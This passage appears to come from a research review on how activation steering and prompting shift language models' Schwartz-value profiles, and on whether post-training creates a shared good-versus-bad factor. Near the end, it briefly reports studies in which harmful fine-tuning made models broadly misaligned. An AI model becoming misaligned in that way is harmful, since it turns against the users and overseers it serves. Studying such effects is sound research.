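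*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) has the largest table of this kind, covering 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, in three models. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a side effect, whereas random vectors had almost no effect. One pattern, which contrasts elaborate answers with terse ones, explained about 64% of the variance in the table. But when Ong and colleagues scored the same behaviours in unsteered text, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6% to 10.0% of the variance. An intervention can therefore create a dominant shared factor that is largely absent from the model's ordinary behaviour.

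The side effects of steering can also be asymmetric. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A correlation between the two behaviors would not show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

### Steering individual Schwartz values

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) come closest to producing the ideal table for values. They divided Schwartz's circle into 20 values, built a steering vector for each, and measured how often the steered model chose answers expressing each of the other 19.

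Several steering methods raised the target value about equally well in Qwen3.5-9B. Steering with the average difference between answers that express a value and neutral ones made the model choose target answers 11.7 percentage points more often, and steering with a vector optimised to produce those answers gave an increase of 9.6 points. The averaged vectors also tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposite ones, as Schwartz's theory predicts, while the side effects of the optimised vectors were much less predictable.

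This is evidence that the value vectors don't all do the same thing, but it can't show how large their shared effect is, because Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each vector and the average change in each measured value before testing for the circle. If every vector had raised every value by ten points, the subtraction would have removed the entire effect.

The researchers also compared the vectors themselves with Schwartz's circle of values, after subtracting the average vector. For the best method, the similarities between vectors correlated at .51 with those Schwartz's theory predicts. A single good-against-bad axis could produce a correlation this high. If the vectors on one half of the circle all pointed one way and those on the other half pointed the opposite way, their similarities would correlate at about .55 with those of the ideal circle. However, the plots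 show openness to change apart from conservation, which one such axis wouldn't explain. Some of the structure may also come from training texts that express several values at once. When the researchers favoured texts with a single value, the correlation fell from .51 to .31.

Prompts can also steer values. Han and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to value power, which lowered universalism by 1.10 and raised achievement by 0.49. A factor that contrasts good values with bad ones would produce the same pattern. Han and colleagues also found the expected conflict between security and stimulation, which such a factor explains less easily.

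Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, compared role prompts with steering by individual features. They measured 17 values, such as resilience and avoiding uncertainty, in two small models. A role prompt changed an average of 14.6 values in one model and 7.7 in the other, while steering a feature changed 4.3 and 4.2. Steering may be more precise than prompting, or just weaker. Kang and colleagues counted any change in a score, however small, so some may be noise.

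Other studies cover only part of the table. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), models had to express five values at once, at different target strengths. The value with the highest target dominated, and negative targets mostly weakened a value without reversing it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a vector contrasting two groups of moral concerns. In the models where this vector controlled answers to a moral questionnaire, it also shifted answers to Schwartz's questionnaire as theory predicts. That supports convergent validity, but a single contrast can't show whether ten values are distinct.

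Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, trained a separate add-on for each of 19 Schwartz values, which would be ideal for filling in the table. However, they measured success by comparing each response with a user's whole value profile, so they did not test whether the add-on for security, for example, also changes benevolence. *Model vs. User* (2026) steers only two value trade-offs, so the effects on the remaining values are unknown.

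### Does post-training produce the shared factor?

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers teach it to follow instructions and behave acceptably, a stage called post-training. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that this stage produces their component, because companies may train models both to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. But they also point out that scores on the component differ widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 5.52 and its Gemini-2.5-Pro scored −7.54.

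Such a gap makes a deliberate company-wide target unlikely. It is weaker evidence against post-training in general as the cause, since a company may post-train two models differently. The models may also differ in their earlier training, so the gap doesn't identify a cause.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Have Values?* that the value profiles of 106 models were much more alike than people's, and they attribute this to current alignment practices. Even if they are right, a common profile is different from a shared factor. Post-training would make benevolence and security correlate across models only if it raised both values more in some models than in others.

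Evidence is mixed on whether post-training blurs distinctions between values. In Abootorabi and colleagues' comparison, the averaged vectors matched the circle at .46 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and at .24 in the instruction-tuned version, which is consistent with blurring. But because they subtracted the average vector in both versions, we can't tell whether the shared part grew. In Song and colleagues' questionnaire results, by contrast, instruction tuning increased the share of variance that the values explained on the original items.

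Emergent misalignment suggests that some of the common structure exists earlier. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. It had still been post-trained to be helpful, so it wasn't a base model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examined pretrained models, whose internal activity on the test questions could predict how aligned their answers would be after later harmful training. Pretraining may therefore supply a general contrast between good and bad characters, and post-training may determine where each model falls between them.

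Plisiecki and colleagues recommend experiments on open models with saved training checkpoints. To test where a correlation comes from, researchers would also need several versions of the same base model, each with different post-training. Questionnaires that ask for ratings would be a poor choice for the base model, because Serapio-García and colleagues found almost no agreement between two personality inventories in such models. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to prepared answers, which does not require it to follow instructions, but they would first have to show that those probabilities measure values reliably.
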